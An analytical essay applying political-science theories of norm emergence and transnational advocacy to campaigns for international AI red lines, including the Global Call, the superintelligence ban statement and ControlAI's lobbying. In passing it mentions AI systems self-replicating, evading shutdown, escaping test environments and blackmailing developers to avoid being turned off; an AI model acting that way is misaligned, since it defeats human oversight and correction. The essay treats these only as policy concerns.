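# Transnational advocacy networks, the norm life cycle and campaigns for AI red lines

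## Norms, advocacy networks and the campaigns for AI red lines

An AI red line is a proposed prohibition on a use of AI, a behaviour of AI systems, or the development of a kind of AI. Coalitions of scientists and non-governmental organisations are asking states to adopt such prohibitions. Some proposals are narrow, such as a rule that no AI system may order a nuclear launch. The most sweeping is a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The campaigners cannot pass laws or sign treaties, so they have to persuade governments to act.

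Earlier campaigners, such as those against landmines or for women's suffrage, started from much the same position. From the 1990s on, political scientists used the histories of such campaigns to work out how a demand from private individuals becomes a rule that states accept, and why it often does not. Their central concept is the norm.

### What counts as a norm

A norm is a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. The American political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink made this wording standard with a 1998 article. "Appropriate" means that people judge the behaviour as right or wrong, not just as clever or foolish. "Given identity" means that the standard applies to a particular group, such as doctors, army officers or, in the AI campaigns, mostly states that want to be considered responsible.

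Behaviour can be regular without being governed by a norm. Most states have never trained a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, because they lack the money and the chips. If one started tomorrow, it would break no rule that other states recognise. When somebody breaks a norm, others condemn the breach, and the violator denies it or pleads an exception. Researchers therefore study how governments defend their actions as well as the actions themselves, and they do not treat a single violation as proof that a norm no longer holds.

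Interests are harder to separate from norms because the two can look identical from outside. A government might keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions out of interest, because it fears a malfunction, and it would then do so even if no other country cared. If it held a norm against delegating these decisions, it would refuse even when delegation looked advantageous. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) sets out power, interests and ideas (which include norms) as three broad explanations for international AI rules. Campaigners tend to appeal to interests and ideas together. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a petition to governments from September 2025, describe red lines both as a "lowest common denominator" that even rival governments have an interest in and as limits on "universally unacceptable" risks. The difference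 affects strategy. If interest is enough, governments mainly need information and some way to trust one another; otherwise, somebody has to change their minds about what a decent state does.

Laws, unlike norms, are rules that an authorized body has enacted or that states have accepted as binding. A norm doesn't need a law to exist, and a law is still a law even if nobody feels bound by it. Soft law falls between the two and consists of recommendations, declarations and codes of conduct that carry no legal obligation. Tallberg and colleagues judged in 2023 that global AI governance leaned mainly towards soft law.

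Two examples from the AI field show how much formal texts and state practice can differ. In 2024 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The agreement is not backed by a treaty, but it may be the beginning of a norm. In 2021 all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation against using AI for social scoring (the rating of citizens by their conduct) and mass surveillance. Unanimous adoption is weak evidence that a norm exists, however, because Tallberg and colleagues list mass surveillance among the purposes for which many governments and public agencies already use AI.

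### Advocacy network or epistemic community?

A norm entrepreneur is a person or organisation that tries to persuade others to adopt a new norm. Norm entrepreneurs usually work in groups, and political scientists have described two kinds.

Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink used the term transnational advocacy network for actors in several countries who work on one issue, share values and exchange a lot of information. Human rights activists are the classic case. When such a network succeeds, it does so through publicity, persuasion and embarrassment. Peter Haas used the term epistemic community for a network of experts whose influence rests on recognised knowledge and shared beliefs about cause and effect. His examples include the atmospheric scientists who helped bring about the rules against ozone-depleting chemicals. Governments turn to these experts because they are uncertain what will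 happen if they do nothing, and the experts can tell them.

The AI coalitions fit the first description better than the second, even though they contain many eminent AI researchers. Their members are linked by dense exchange and share the value judgement that nobody should be allowed to run certain risks. Three organisations launched the Global Call with 20 partner organisations, and its organisers report six workshops in five countries within six months and contacts with diplomats from more than twenty countries. The campaigns also overlap in membership. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems, signed the Global Call and later endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, organised the Statement on Superintelligence and endorsed the same declaration, and its president signed the Global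 Call.

The campaign's signatories lack an agreed technical account of where the danger begins. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that it endorses no specific red line and that its organisers' explanations may not match the views of every signatory. An epistemic community would be expected to supply that account. The group closest to such a community is a smaller circle of Chinese and Western scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety and agreed on a list of dangerous capabilities in the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The advocacy network therefore probably contains an epistemic community, but the network represents more people and its demands go beyond what those experts have agreed on.

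### Three kinds of red line

The organisers of the Global Call sort their examples into AI uses and AI behaviours, but two of the four items they list as behaviours are really bans on development. One covers systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without human authorisation, and the other covers systems that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of them. A separate category for development is clearer, especially because the most ambitious campaign deals only with development.

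| Kind of red line | Examples | Who must obey | What might reveal a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Mass surveillance; AI command of nuclear weapons; AI that poses as a human | The government, army or company that uses the system | Victims, leaks, purchasing records |
| Prohibited behaviour of systems | Self-replication without authorisation; evading shutdown | The developer, and whoever runs the system | Tests before release, monitoring, accidents |
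| Prohibited development | Superintelligence | The few companies and states able to build it | Inspection of data centres, chips and training runs |

Red lines on uses prohibit what people do with an AI system, and the software itself may be harmless. The same face recognition that unlocks a phone can track a dissident through a city. A ban on mass surveillance therefore binds police forces and intelligence services, so the state that would enforce the ban is also the most likely to break it. Some breaches are easier to detect than others. Someone deceived by a chatbot may find out, but an outsider has little chance of learning how much of a nuclear command system runs on AI, and a state that wanted to prove its compliance would have to reveal its most closely guarded secrets to a rival.

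Red lines on AI behaviours raise an odder problem, because norms apply to actors who can be ashamed or make excuses, and an AI system is not, for this purpose, such an actor. The duty therefore has to fall on the developer, with the state as supervisor. Somebody must then define the forbidden behaviour in measurable terms, such as how reliably a model must copy itself to another computer, and with how much help, before it counts as "capable" of self-replication. Companies already set such thresholds differently. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), one of the Global Call's organisers, points out in *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* that OpenAI set a threshold at a fivefold acceleration of AI research and Anthropic at a twofold one. Shutdown is even harder to measure, because engineers can test whether a system switches off under ordinary conditions, but the red line concerns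 a system that has already escaped control, and such tests may be poor evidence about that.

A ban on developing superintelligence has to work before such a system exists. Nobody can test whether a model surpasses humans at essentially all cognitive tasks until it has been trained, and by then the ban has been broken. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor inputs, such as large stocks of specialised chips, and treat some quantity of them as a proxy for superintelligence. That threshold will be too strict for some harmless projects, or too loose once developers can build equally capable models with fewer inputs.

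A ban on superintelligence has to bind fewer actors than a ban on mass surveillance, but all of them must comply. On the campaigners' own view of the danger, a country that gives up superintelligence protects nobody if another goes ahead, whereas a country that gives up mass surveillance protects its own citizens whatever its neighbours do.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. CeSIA organised it with The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

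The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026, and to ensure that these are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". They want the agreement to build on existing international frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold all providers of advanced AI to the same thresholds. The text does not specify exactly what governments should forbid, which the organisers leave to talks between scientists and diplomats.

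The organisers' explanatory notes are more specific about enforcement. A treaty would stop companies from moving to the laxest country. National regulators would license advanced systems, require safety audits and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, could check compliance. However, the signatories endorsed only the shorter text, not these notes.

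At the launch, the organisers counted more than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations as signatories, according to their press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). By July 2026, there were more than 300 individuals and more than 90 organisations. Most of the growth in organisations had come by December 2025, when CeSIA gave the figure as "90+". No states have signed because the organisers invite only individuals and organisations to do so. The list therefore measures the size of the coalition but does not directly measure adoption.

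The organisers also report that the same six areas of risk came up "independently" at every workshop: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; autonomous weapons (the subject of a much older campaign); mass manipulation; and children's safety. This agreement is encouraging for them, but "independently" seems too strong because the workshops all belonged to one campaign with a published list of examples. The six areas do not include mass surveillance, although 193 states have at least adopted a text on it.

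### The Statement on Superintelligence and the Pro-Human AI Declaration

In October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence demand. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence that would stay in place until scientists broadly agree that the work can be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

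The Statement is clear about what it would prohibit but leaves almost everything else open. It is not addressed to anyone, although only governments could enforce such a prohibition. It also does not set a deadline, name an enforcement body or specify who would decide that scientists agree or that the public has consented. The organisers of the Global Call define red lines as limits that hold "under any circumstances", whereas the Statement's prohibition could be lifted if those two conditions were met.

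An American poll released with the Statement gives some idea of how far off the second condition was. Transformer reports that 30% of adults said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% would allow it only after confirmation that it was safe and controllable. The 34% hold a position close to the Statement's own, while the 30% would oppose development whatever the scientific consensus.

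*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, has the declared purpose of keeping humans in charge of artificial intelligence. This aim is wider than any single prohibition, and a government could profess it without forbidding anything. The endorsers include many American trade unions, religious bodies and civic groups, as well as organisations that already campaigned on AI risk, such as ControlAI, which lobbies legislators for limits on superintelligence. The declaration broadens the coalition within the United States more than it extends it abroad, which may be more useful for a campaign that needs American support.

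### What the organisers now say about the end of 2026

The Global Call is the campaign with a deadline, the end of 2026, which is nearly here, but its organisers never gave that date one fixed meaning. The text that people signed requires an international agreement with working enforcement by then. In the explanatory notes to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the date marks only the start of negotiations, through either a UN General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by ministers of willing states. Starting negotiations by then was always the realistic goal, because treaties commonly take years to negotiate.

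In December 2025 CeSIA was aiming for a General Assembly resolution in September 2026. It also defined seven levels of success. The highest is a UN resolution that opens negotiations by the end of 2026, and the second is a G7 statement or UN resolution that mentions red lines. CeSIA would count the third-highest level, "policy norm", as reached if international forums put the coordination of risk thresholds on their agendas, or if AI companies signed a shared statement. Under the definition political scientists use, an agenda item is a sign that somebody is trying to create a norm, but it is not yet a norm itself.

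By the spring of 2026, the emphasis had shifted away from the end-of-2026 deadline. In its recruitment notice *The AI industry is where banking was in 2006*, CeSIA gave itself 18 months to build the capacity to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones, and did not mention the deadline. The campaign's website still listed it in July, and the organisers do not seem to have publicly extended or withdrawn it since.

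They have, however, criticised the substitutes. On 9 November 2026 France, which CeSIA had called the ideal state to champion red lines, hosted the signing of a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. In the text, published by the Élysée as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories reaffirm a "shared interest and common responsibility" in building safe AI. Six countries and ten companies signed, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*; the United States and China did not. The companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

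Senior UN officials have meanwhile taken up parts of the demand. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). On 24 November, the UN Secretary-General urged states to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). His timetable runs to November 2027, about when CeSIA's 18 months end.

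## How a norm emerges, spreads and becomes taken for granted

When senior UN officials call for limits on AI, they may be starting a norm, spreading an existing one, or only making speeches. Political scientists usually tell these apart with a model called the norm life cycle. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) developed it in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* from the histories of earlier campaigns, mainly those for women's suffrage and the laws of war.

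"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" divides a norm's history into emergence, cascade and internalization. The cascade begins at a tipping point, when a critical mass of states has adopted the norm. Many emerging norms never reach the tipping point.

| Stage | Who drives it | Typical motives | Main mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence | Norm entrepreneurs, working through organisations | Empathy, altruism, commitment to an idea | Persuasion |
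| Cascade | States that already hold the norm, international organisations, advocacy networks | Legitimacy, conformity, esteem (on the part of the states that give in) | Socialization and imitation |
| Internalization | Professions and state bureaucracies | Hardly any conscious motive | Habit, training, institutions |

### From persuasion to habit

The Swiss banker Henry Dunant is a model case of a norm entrepreneur. His experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859 led him to help found the organisation that became the International Committee of the Red Cross. It promoted the first Geneva Convention, a treaty to protect medical staff and the wounded. Commanders at the time treated captured medical staff as spoils of war. Dunant and his colleagues had to convince them that they could spare these people and still win.

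Dunant had little to gain for himself. Motives are less clear in the AI campaigns, because campaigners who believe that superintelligence could kill everybody also see themselves as potential victims. Finnemore and Sikkink allow for such cases, arguing that many norm entrepreneurs act on a new understanding of their interests, as the suffragists did when most women did not yet want the vote. They also hold that a campaigner's final aim is to change what people consider good, rather than what they consider true. Opponents of superintelligence have to do both, and changing factual beliefs may be harder, since a government that doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to consider the ethics.

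After the tipping point, governments begin to adopt the norm even when nobody at home demands it. Finnemore and Sikkink find some scholars' comparison of this process to contagion too passive, because states that hold the norm press others to adopt it. They use diplomatic praise and censure, sometimes backed by sanctions or rewards. International organisations and activists also monitor who complies. After its treaty was signed, for example, the Red Cross helped states teach the new rules to their soldiers, and it collected and publicised reports of violations.

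Governments give in partly for legitimacy, because citizens judge their government by what other countries say about it. Governments also want to belong, and leaders want others to think well of them and to think well of themselves. Once enough states have adopted a norm, following it becomes part of what it means to be a normal state, or a liberal or European one. The evidence on belonging and esteem comes mostly from psychological research on individuals, and Finnemore and Sikkink admit that generalising from people to states is difficult.

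A norm is internalized when people no longer discuss it. Few people today, for example, debate whether women should vote. People internalize norms through repetition and, to a large extent, through professional training, which teaches them what to value as well as what to know. Internalized norms are hard to observe because nobody needs to defend them. In AI, engineers would be the obvious group to hold such norms and pass them on. If they found it unthinkable to train a system that people could not switch off, much less inspection would be needed.

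### The suffrage figures

The best numbers behind the model come from a study of women's suffrage by the sociologists Francisco Ramirez, Yasemin Soysal and Suzanne Shanahan, which Finnemore and Sikkink use as their main illustration. The count starts with the 1848 women's rights convention at Seneca Falls in the United States. By 1930, twenty countries had given women the vote, or about one every four years. Some forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years, or more than two a year.

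The reasons for adoption also changed. Before 1930, no country introduced women's suffrage without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but afterwards countries did so without it. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage before any great power did. The United States and the United Kingdom, home to many of the best-known campaigners, followed ten to twenty years later.

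These figures fit the model, but they do not show that peer pressure caused the acceleration. France, Italy and Japan gave women the vote between 1944 and 1946, as the Second World War ended. New states such as India adopted universal suffrage in their first constitutions. War and decolonisation would probably have raised the count even if no government had cared what the others thought. Finnemore and Sikkink say that scholars had no theory of why norms tip and no way to predict when. They had only a rough observation that norms seldom tip before a third of states have adopted them.

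They also suspect that norms now spread faster, which they attribute to better communications and the growth of international organisations. Suffrage took about eighty years to reach its tipping point, whereas the norm against violence against women went from emergence to cascade in less than twenty. The Global Call's deadline allowed far less time, only about fifteen months. If AI prohibitions develop as suffrage did, campaigners can for now expect little from governments that face no pressure at home.

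### Framing and grafting

Older norms and interests usually shape how people see a practice before norm entrepreneurs start campaigning, so campaigners try to change the terms in which people discuss it. Social scientists call this framing. Finnemore and Sikkink give the example of the campaign against female genital mutilation, which made little headway while people called the practice "female circumcision", because many societies value male circumcision. Support grew after activists replaced "circumcision" with "mutilation" and presented the practice as a form of "violence against women".

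Campaigners can also attach a new norm to one that people already accept. The political scientist Richard Price, who studied the bans on chemical weapons and landmines, calls this grafting. States had prohibited poison long before modern chemical warfare, and Price argues that the association with poison helped sustain the ban on chemical weapons. Someone usually has to argue for such a link, in this case by making the case that a gas shell is a kind of poison rather than just another shell.

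Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, tried a graft of this sort in July 2026. Its *Drawing the Line* (2026) argues that red lines apply existing human rights law to AI and create no new obligations. The organisation wants to prohibit biometric mass surveillance (identifying large numbers of people by their faces or other bodily features), social scoring, predictive policing and systems designed to manipulate people. Grounding the red lines in existing law is sensible because most governments have signed human rights treaties, and one that objects has to explain why AI should be an exception.

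Grafting a red line onto human rights law may not produce an actual prohibition. As Global Partners Digital acknowledges, human rights law lets states restrict privacy when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. An interior minister could accept the whole argument and still insist that face recognition in railway stations passes this test. A case-by-case test is weaker than a red line, which the organisation defines as covering harms that no safeguard can make acceptable.

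It also helps only where governments care about the older norm. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, compares delegations' statements at a UN meeting on AI in July 2026. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. The statement of the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Japan and Türkiye. These omissions do not mean that the governments reject human rights, but they suggest that an appeal to human rights will not win support in every region.

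A ban on developing superintelligence is harder to graft onto an existing norm. Campaigners could invoke the right to life, but governments would have to extend it from known dangers to one that is predicted and disputed. Human control is perhaps a better choice. Campaigners could argue that the principle behind the American-Chinese agreement on nuclear weapons also rules out building a system that nobody can control, though either government could answer that it agreed only to a rule about weapons.

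### Which norms succeed?

Finnemore and Sikkink collected hypotheses about what helps a norm spread. The table applies them to a ban on biometric mass surveillance, as an example of a prohibited use, and to a ban on developing superintelligence. The ratings are rough judgements.

| A norm spreads more easily if | Biometric mass surveillance | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| it is clear and specific | Medium | Low |
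| it claims to be good for all people everywhere | Medium | Medium to high |
| it protects vulnerable people from bodily harm, with a short chain from cause to effect | Low to medium | Low so far |
| it fits existing norms | High | Low |
| states that others admire already hold it | Medium | Low |
| it follows a great shock | Low | Low so far |

A ban on mass surveillance with face recognition is clear in one respect, because a police force knows whether it has connected face recognition to its street cameras, but people can dispute what counts as "mass". The demand for a ban on superintelligence fits into one sentence, which suits a petition, but it sets no measurable threshold.

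The superintelligence campaign does best on universal appeal, because human extinction would affect every country. But the sociologists John Boli and George Thomas count "rational progress" among the central principles of world culture, and a ban on more capable technology seems to conflict with it. The Statement on Superintelligence reduces this conflict by attaching conditions to its ban. A surveillance ban appeals to individual freedom, another widespread value, but governments can oppose the ban on public security grounds.

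Keck and Sikkink's hypothesis about bodily harm fits the landmine campaign, which used graphic pictures of injuries. Superintelligence has no victims to photograph, so its opponents have to argue through several disputed steps, from a training run to a loss of control to deaths. Surveillance has real victims, but the injury is mostly to privacy and liberty, and physical harm comes later, through arrest or worse.

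This hypothesis favours prohibitions less prominent in the campaigns, such as those on sexual deepfakes and the manipulation of children. Politicians already raise these concerns. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that at the July meeting the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked that any future agreement put children's safety first. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, cited a reported figure that 96% of deepfake content targets women and girls.

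Many of the people who campaigned against slavery and for women's suffrage campaigned with similar energy against alcohol, but the norm of temperance never reached a tipping point. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger when the public learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and secondhand smoke, which harm people who never chose the risk. AI campaigners might therefore do better to emphasize harm to bystanders than harm to users.

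Among admired states and blocs, the EU already bans some uses of AI under its AI Act, including some police uses of face recognition, with exceptions. No major power has banned the development of superintelligence. Finnemore and Sikkink also expect states that feel insecure about their standing to adopt new norms most eagerly, which suggests that middle powers looking for a role would adopt AI red lines more eagerly than the United States.

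The shocks they have in mind are wars and depressions, which discredit the ideas of the losing side. The AI incidents of 2026 are not on that scale. Timing is the only rating in the table that could change within a day. A disaster caused by an AI system that escaped control would strengthen the case against superintelligence far more than the case against surveillance.

These ratings should not be combined into a forecast. Finnemore and Sikkink drew their hypotheses mostly from campaigns that had succeeded, so they could not check how many failed campaigns had the same advantages. Price rejects the idea that a norm's content determines whether it succeeds. He argues that chemical weapons are no more terrible than other weapons, yet states singled them out for prohibition. If he is right, a proposed norm fits poorly with existing norms partly because campaigners have not yet connected them.

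### The United Nations as a platform

Every international norm entrepreneur needs an organisation to work from. Some build one, as Dunant did. Others use an existing organisation, which has more reach, but its staff, members and habits change the norms it promotes. At the World Bank, for example, economists resisted norms about basic human needs because they could not quantify many of the benefits.

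In 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, neither of which is tasked with making rules. Guterres's spokesman described their tasks in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses the research and reports every year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives states and other interested parties a place to discuss AI governance.

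The Dialogue first met on 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. EJIL: Talk! reports that more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended. *首届全球人工智能治理对话在日内瓦举行* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reports about 1,500 delegates on the opening day, so the two figures probably count different groups. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and effects of AI, capacity-building and the gaps between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. The Panel presented a report that its 40 experts had written in three months.

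Global Partners Digital asked the Dialogue's co-chairs to include red lines in the official outcome. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* records that participants in a related gathering also pressed for agreed red lines, and for a duty on developers to keep their systems controllable. Xinhua reported that the Dialogue ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of governance, wording that contains no prohibition.

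Delegations did share an interest in universal access to AI, according to EJIL: Talk!. Their statements offered very little on a forum that would stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security. Finnemore and Sikkink's point about platforms explains this fairly well. Most UN members have no frontier AI company and worry about being left behind, so the norm with the best prospects there may be that every country should have AI. That norm is compatible with red lines, but the two compete for attention. In October, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) still described the absence of red lines, particularly for uncontrollable AI, as the global deficit in AI governance. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

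The human rights chief, Volker Türk, was more direct. On 7 September he told the Human Rights Council, the UN's main intergovernmental body for human rights, that countries which host AI or belong to its supply chains must "come together around agreed red lines" (quoted in The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*). He was right to single out these few countries, because they are the ones able to enforce a limit on frontier AI. He also suggested where a line might run, saying that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful" (quoted by Stanciuc). But a developer may not learn that a system fails this test until it has escaped.

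A week later Türk published an open letter with more practical demands. *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that he called self-regulation by companies "nowhere near sufficient". He asked the host countries to make companies report serious incidents, to verify what AI systems can do, and to require human rights due diligence, in which companies look for and prevent harm to people's rights. He also wanted China and the United States to align their approaches. These measures would regulate frontier AI and might reveal when a red line had been crossed, but none is a prohibition.

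### Do UN endorsements mean that the norm has spread?

International organisations are active both before and after the tipping point in the life cycle, so their involvement alone does not show which stage a norm has reached. During a cascade, their officials press the remaining states to meet a standard that many others already meet. Türk was asking states to create a standard. Nobody had yet agreed on any red lines, so governments had nothing to comply with. He was therefore acting as a norm entrepreneur, with a better platform than an NGO has, and his call belongs to the emergence stage, as does the Secretary-General's appeal in November.

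Formal adoption by an international organisation would mean more than a speech or an open letter, which commits only the official behind it. A Human Rights Council resolution, for example, would carry the votes of governments. Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) argue that formal adoption writes norms into law and policy and makes further cascades more likely. Squatrito makes a similar point about organisations' policy commitments in *Why international organizations commit*. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reports that countries were bringing competing AI proposals to the session that Türk addressed. In terms of formal adoption, the norm against mass surveillance is ahead of the one against superintelligence because of the UNESCO recommendation.

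The General Assembly formally set up the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus, but states agreed at most to discuss AI together. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that institutions help a norm towards its cascade when they define what counts as a violation and set out how states will respond to one. The two new bodies do neither for any red line. A more generous reading is possible, because Finnemore and Sikkink also think that new procedures can gradually and unintentionally bring governments closer together, as officials who keep meeting come to trust one another. They took this idea from theories of European integration, a process that has lasted for decades.

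## The four kinds of pressure that advocacy networks use

Persuasion is the main mechanism in a norm's first stage, but the life cycle does not explain how a small group with no seat in any parliament persuades a government. In *Activists Beyond Borders*, Keck and Sikkink (1998) studied how networks working on human rights, the environment and violence against women do this. They found that networks rely on information politics, symbolic politics, leverage politics and accountability politics. Most campaigns combine these four.

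### Information politics

Information politics means producing credible information quickly and getting it to people who can act on it. After the Argentine army seized power in 1976, it secretly kidnapped thousands of people and denied holding them. Local human rights groups collected names and testimony. Amnesty International sent a mission that November and published its evidence abroad, which let foreign politicians challenge the denials. Keck and Sikkink stress that activists need testimony as well as statistics, because statistics alone rarely persuade people to act.

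The AI networks have less to report, because the harm they most want to prevent has not happened, so much of their information is expert opinion. In 2023, for example, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, persuaded hundreds of researchers and the heads of leading AI companies to sign a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement shows that serious people are worried, but not how large the risk is, and campaigners can be careless when they put a number on it. The environmental group Food & Water Watch says in *Congress*, a petition to American legislators, that top AI scientists put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 10%. Some do, but when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the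 wording of the question.

Insiders' testimony may carry more weight. In September 2026 three US senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that people who knew of the negotiations said an Anthropic researcher's resignation had largely prompted the talks, though recent cyber incidents had also alarmed Congress.

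### ControlAI's pipeline

ControlAI runs the most systematic information campaign. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour compare its method to a sales funnel in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). Staff approach legislators they have never met, brief them on the risk of extinction, and end each meeting by asking them to sign a public statement. Staff later encourage the signatories to speak out and to act in parliament. Each step has a metric that a new employee can work on raising.

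| Step in the UK | Count | What the politician has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing | More than 160 meetings by May 2026 | Nothing |
| Signing the campaign statement | 125 people by May 2026 | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems |
| Speaking out after a briefing | 21 declarations | Mentioning extinction, or the need to prevent superintelligence |
| Signing a letter to the Prime Minister | More than 70 people in September 2026 | A ban in the UK and an international agreement |

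The figure of 125 overstates support for a prohibition. Those legislators agreed that superintelligence would compromise national and global security and asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation, but they did not ask for a ban. The September letter is better evidence of support for a ban. ControlAI planned to build a coalition around the problem before arguing for prohibition, as its staff explain in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*.

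Most of the British figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found, and they disclose this conflict of interest. They report that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. That rate is high, but legislators who agree to meet an unfamiliar group are probably more open to its message than those who decline.

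The same assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. ControlAI gained the support of about 94 parliamentarians a year, roughly twice as many as Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature law. But signatures do not guarantee legislation. Zero Hour has collected signatures from 246 parliamentarians, and MPs still voted to adjourn the debate on its bill in January 2025. Friends of the Earth got its law, the Climate Change Act of 2008, within three and a half years. More than 100 organisations joined its campaign and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, whereas ControlAI's British subscribers had sent some 10,000 emails by May.

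ControlAI is growing faster abroad. *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) counted 279 briefed lawmakers in March 2026. By August, ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* put the total at more than 400 in the UK, the United States, Canada and Germany. ControlAI reports that one employee in Canada briefed 34 legislators in February alone, and that the work there led to parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. More than 30 Canadian legislators have signed a statement that goes further than the British one. In it, ControlAI asks Canada to negotiate an international regime that prohibits superintelligence and verifies compliance.

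British supporters have moved from signatures to legislation. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, which ControlAI had drafted, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The letter in the table followed three days later. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that its signatories included 15 former ministers and asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to pursue a treaty during the UK's G20 presidency. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Without government support it has little chance, since bills from individual MPs very rarely become law. In November the Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake was preparing to lead the first House of Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies,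 2026).

Keck and Sikkink distinguish five levels of influence. A network can put an issue on the agenda, change what governments say, change their procedures, change their policies or change their behaviour. ControlAI has clearly reached the lowest level, agenda-setting, in Britain and Canada, but it has not yet changed the British government's stated position.

### The 50-million-dollar plan

Miotti and colleagues want to repeat the British campaign on a larger scale. With 50 million dollars a year, they would hire about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough to reach every member within three to six months. They would also match the British effort in the other G7 countries and the EU institutions, and buy about two billion advertising impressions. They estimate that this budget would give them about a 10% chance of achieving an international ban, and that 500 million would give them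 about 30%.

The staffing figures are plausible because ControlAI knows from experience how many briefings produce a signature. The probabilities are much harder to defend because it has no comparable record of turning signatures into government policy, let alone into a treaty.

Miotti and colleagues argue that they need less money than other campaigns because almost nobody wants to die from superintelligence, so there is little conflict of interest to overcome. There is little conflict over avoiding extinction, but there is over a ban. They themselves expect countries to lose economic and military advantages under a ban, and companies would lose far more. lgonza and a co-author found that British ministers held at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair because ControlAI had concentrated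 on backbenchers, but ministers negotiate treaties.

Briefings could also backfire if they convince politicians that superintelligence would be powerful but not that it would be uncontrollable. ControlAI defines superintelligence as AI more powerful than any nation, and a politician who hears this may conclude that his own nation should build it first. Miotti and colleagues expect countries' interests to align once leaders understand that everybody would die, but this requires leaders to believe that nobody could control such a system.

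### The nuclear comparison as symbolic politics

Symbolic politics means using events, images or stories to help a distant audience make sense of a situation. Keck and Sikkink give the example of the 1973 military coup in Chile. Chile was known as one of the most stable democracies in Latin America, so if soldiers could overthrow the government and torture its supporters there, they could do it anywhere. The coup drew many people into human rights work.

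AI campaigners borrow their main symbol from nuclear weapons. ControlAI says in a headline on its website that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The CAIS statement was more careful. It listed extinction from AI as a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but did not equate the size of the risks.

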